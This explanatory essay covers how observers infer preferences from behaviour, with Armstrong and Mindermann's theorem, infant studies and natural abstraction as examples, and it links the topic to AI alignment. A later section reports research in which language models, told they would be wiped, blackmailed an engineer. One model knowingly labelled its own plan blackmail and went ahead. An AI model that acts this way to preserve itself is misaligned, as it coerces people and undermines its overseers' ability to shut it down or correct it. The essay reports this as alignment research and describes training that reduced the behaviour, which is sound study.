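The four cases were equally likely beforehand, so the probability that she prefers the bakery is 0.909 / 1.09, or 83%. The observer started with a 50% probability that she didn't know, but anything above about 8% would have been enough to favour the bakery.

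Rane and colleagues also give an upper limit on how much the two kinds of observer can differ in the value of the plans they learn:

gap ≤ γ × R_max / (1 − γ)² × (largest difference between T and T̃)

R_max is the largest possible reward for one step, and γ, which is below 1, sets how much future rewards count. The limit is too high to be very informative in a case like Alice's. If she believes an open door is locked, the difference is 2, the largest possible. With γ = 0.9 and R_max = 1, the limit is then 180, but no two plans can differ by more than 20. The simulations in the same paper are better evidence that the error happens.

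Allowing for ignorance carries its own risk, because an observer can explain away any choice by supposing that the person overlooked something. If a patient refuses a treatment, a medical assistant built this way might decide that the patient really wants it but hasn't understood the benefits, and so give too little weight to the refusal.

### People reading other people's paths

To see whether people make this kind of inference, Rane and colleagues showed 100 participants the paths of four simulated people through three mazes each. The mazes had a pink goal, a yellow goal and dark blue blocks. Some blocks contained light blue notches, which a person could walk through. Two of the simulated people used the notches, and two treated every block as solid. Participants then said whether each simulated person had realised the notches were passable and whether that person preferred the pink goal.

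In three of the four cases, 98% or 99% of participants correctly identified the person's preference. In the hardest case, the person preferred pink but overlooked the notches, so they reached pink in only one maze and settled for yellow in the other two. Of the participants, 70% got this case right, well above chance. The standard model gave the wrong answer with high confidence, while the model that also inferred the construal gave the right one. That model's answers correlated with people's at 0.970, against 0.757 for the standard model, but each correlation is based on only four cases.

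The instructions helped the participants considerably by telling them that each person would always pick their preferred goal if they thought it was accessible, and that someone who overlooked the notches might think it wasn't. So the experiment shows that people can combine these two facts, but not that they would have thought of the second one themselves. Yuyan Luo's experiments, in which infants took account of what the person reaching could see, are better evidence that people do so without instructions.

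Inferring construals was also made easier for the model because its designers specified that notches were the only thing a person might overlook. On a real street, a person might overlook countless things, as Rane and colleagues acknowledge.

### The same behaviour with the opposite preference

Both observers in the coffee example assume that Alice usually picks the best option she knows about. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what an observer could infer without any such assumption. They describe a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. If π is the person's behaviour, the observer needs a pair for which

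p(R) = π

The trouble is that for every reward function, some planner produces exactly the observed behaviour. Suppose Alice goes to the bakery whenever she can. All of these descriptions fit:

- She likes the bakery and plans well.
- She hates the bakery and always plans as badly as possible.
- She wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- She wants only to make exactly the movements she makes.

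Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes the observer knows exactly what she would do in every situation. The observer could still have no idea what would be good for her. Whatever it does on her behalf, there is a possible reward function under which the loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

The usual way out of such problems is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and find that it doesn't rescue the observer. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its opposite. Then

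(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π

so the description in which Alice hates the bakery costs only two extra minus signs. The fixed routine is simpler still, since it needs little more than a record of the behaviour itself. The realistic description is probably longer because it has to include her biases in detail, such as how far an irrelevant number changes what she would pay for chocolate, and why it has less effect on what she would pay for wine. That last step is a conjecture, which they support with examples. The result also depends on a reasonable choice of programming language, since a contrived one could make any description short.

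People nevertheless often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share "normative assumptions" about what counts as roughly rational behaviour and which preferences are likely, and that people can't have learned these assumptions from observing behaviour alone.

Unlike the theorem's observer, language models are trained on text full of remarks such as "she only took that job for the money" and "he regretted it the next day", so they can learn how people usually attribute preferences. Under the theorem, such remarks are just more behaviour, and treating them as mostly true is itself an assumption, though one that developers can make deliberately. The assumption has limits, because people's judgements of their own values can shift with something as trivial as the order of the questions.

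A system with a good assumption about how people plan can still be wrong about what someone wants for its own sake. Most people, for example, want money mainly for what it buys. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves for a constructed example that a system that confuses means with ends even slightly can become severely misaligned. Infants may also find this distinction hard, judging by their reactions to the cartoons with the key and the barrier.

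### Is the infants' expectation such an assumption?

Infants expect an agent to take a direct route to its goal. This is the kind of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann call for, because it restricts the planner. An infant who assumes that people move efficiently towards what they want can rule out the possibility that a person hates the bear and keeps reaching for it by mistake. Efficiency is not enough by itself, because a person who only wanted to trace a certain path through the air would also be moving efficiently. Infants seem to assume as well that people reach to get to objects or places, not for the sake of the movement.

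These two assumptions would support only a crude theory of preference. They cover short movements towards visible things, but not procrastination, overconfidence or the other biases that make adult preferences hard to infer.

The theorem concerns only an observer who watches behaviour, so it doesn't imply that the assumptions are innate. An infant also has her own wants and could start from how her reaching relates to them, which is one interpretation of the experiments with Velcro mittens. She would still have to assume that other people are like her.

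A self-supervised network can learn to expect short routes without making any normative assumption. The small networks trained on the Baby Intuitions Benchmark probably did so, since their training rewarded them only for predicting movements, and all four descriptions of Alice predict the same movements. A surprise score can't show which description a system uses, so researchers would have to let the system act for the agent to find out. A system that took the bakery to be Alice's goal would open the gate if it could, while one that had only learned her routine would have no reason to.

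### Would different learners find the same concepts?

If a model passes an infant's tests, one might hope that it has the infant's concepts and will apply them as people do. The best general argument for this hope is the natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the alignment researcher John Wentworth. It holds that the world itself favours certain concepts, so many different learners will find them. For example, the exact position of every molecule in a room is useless for predicting most of what happens outside it, while the temperature and pressure are very useful. In symbols, a good summary f of a system X satisfies

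P( things far away | X ) = P( things far away | f(X) )

at least approximately. Any learner with limited memory has a reason to keep f(X) and discard the rest.

Preferences are plausible candidates for such a summary. If you know that a woman wants the bear, you can predict her reaches from any starting point without remembering the earlier ones. Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, adds that models learn from so much human writing that human-like concepts should at least be available to shape their motives. He contrasts this with evolution, which selected animals for passing on their genes. The animals had no concept of doing so, he argues, and therefore couldn't adopt it as a goal.

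The evidence supports convergence best for objects and simple beliefs. Networks learn to group the parts of an object without labels, and language models use representations of what a character believes. Harm and consent are harder cases, because people draw the boundaries differently. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Their theorem also remains a problem for the hypothesis, because a network could find compact structure behind someone's behaviour and still leave open which part of it we should call the preference.

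Two systems can also agree on ordinary cases while having different concepts. Suppose one system understands consent as saying yes, and another as agreeing freely while knowing the relevant facts. If their answers differ in 1 of every 100 everyday situations, the system with the cruder concept will pass a test of 100 such situations 37% of the time (0.99 to the power of 100). Their answers would differ much more often if AI systems were very persuasive, because people would say yes to things they hadn't freely chosen.

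*Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* explains why alignment can't avoid such unfamiliar cases. An AI system that could do serious damage has to behave safely the first time it gets the opportunity, but it can only have been trained on safer situations. Concepts such as "helpful" and "harmless" therefore have to extend correctly to circumstances nobody has tested. People also disagree about new cases, so a fairer standard is that a model should differ from people no more than they differ from one another. Requiring it to match a single human answer would be unreasonable.

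The best argument for caring how a model learned is that this could help us predict how it will apply its concepts in cases nobody has tested. If it had learned them from an infant's input by an infant's process, we would have some reason to expect it to apply them as people do. Passing the same tests gives us less reason to expect this, because many different concepts fit the same test results.

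### An infant's path is neither necessary nor sufficient

No current model has followed an infant's path closely enough to provide that reassurance. Language models have acquired some of the relevant abilities, such as telling agents from things, without following that path.

An AI system may not need human-like motives to be safe either. Carlsmith argues in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, the essay behind the talk, that alien motives are a serious problem for an AI system that pursues long-term goals with extreme force, but that developers don't have to build such a system. A more limited one could have motives unlike a person's and still behave acceptably. It would need to know what people mean by harm, but it could avoid harm for reasons that no person has.

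Learning concepts the way infants do would also not be enough to align a model. Adults who defraud or assault people learned about objects, goals and preferences as infants in the usual way, and skilled manipulators are often unusually good at working out what people want. Learning to understand people doesn't obviously make an infant kind, and the largest study of whether infants prefer helpers found no sign that they do.

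*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* therefore looks beyond concepts and considers humans' innate social and moral drives as a possible starting point for aligning future systems that work like brains. It argues that people sometimes bring about good outcomes, so sufficiently human-like machines could too. But it describes programming such drives as an unsolved problem. Training a video model on BabyView doesn't help solve it, because the training error doesn't depend on whether the model cares about anyone.

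### Having a concept and being guided by it

Here, a system has a concept of consent if it can tell consent from its absence across varied situations, and it is guided by the concept if that distinction affects what it does. People, too, can have a concept without being guided by it. According to an Alignment Forum post on social status, everything we learn about the world begins in the brain as unlabelled patterns. Some of these patterns, such as the one representing the news that someone finds you attractive, must then somehow trigger social instincts. On this view, the brain needs one mechanism to learn concepts and another to link them to motives.

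*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), for example, studied language models in fictional situations where they could reach their goals by unethical means. In one, a model learns that an engineer is about to wipe it and that he is having an affair. Models that chose to threaten him often wrote out their reasoning first. One wrote that its plan "could be considered blackmail", then went ahead because its goal seemed more important. It had the concept of blackmail and could apply it to its own plan, but it still carried the plan out.

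Kutasov and colleagues tried several ways of improving the behaviour of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. The table shows how often it misbehaved afterwards in three such situations. A token is a word or a piece of a word.

| Further training | Amount of text (tokens) | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| An AI behaves well in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| The same, with more reasoning about ethics | about 30 million | about 3% |
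| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewriting step | – | 19% |

Every example behind the 15% showed an AI doing the right thing, but the training achieved little until the answers also included reasons. The advice data is more revealing because the user faces the dilemma and the model only gives advice. For the training to carry over, the model must have connected what it learned about other people's choices with its own. This resembles the infant tests in which a preference has to persist after a change of place. The carryover suggests that the model already had broad ethical concepts and that the training linked them more closely to its actions.

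Other explanations remain possible, because the final rewriting step may have improved much besides the reasoning. In that step, a model revised each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why their methods work. By "reasoning" they mean the explanations a model gives to users, which may not match how it reaches its decisions.

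Researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution. The better a model could recall the contents, the better it tended to behave in the blackmail test, so it hadn't just memorised the text. When the training also included fictional stories about well-behaved AIs, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%. But models still gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what they themselves think, so a model can evidently learn Claude's values without fully adopting them.

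The same examples of good behaviour can also teach different values. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) trained models first on documents about how they should behave and then on examples. Two models trained on identical examples could adopt different values if their documents differed. This is unsurprising given Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behaviour alone doesn't determine the values behind it. The documents seem to supply the assumptions needed to get from behaviour to values.

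How well such training generalises is still uncertain. Kutasov and colleagues found that training a model directly on dilemmas like those in the test improved its results on the test but not on a separate, broader audit, while a model trained on advice improved on both. Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training often generalises poorly and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, because training on advice can improve behaviour in blackmail scenarios and still fail in situations that resemble neither.

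Developers may also find it harder to tell which concepts guide a model. According to Lindsey, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so researchers increasingly need to inspect internal activity. To learn whether a concept such as consent guides the model, they would have to alter the model's representation of that concept and see whether the model's actions change, not just find the representation with a probe.
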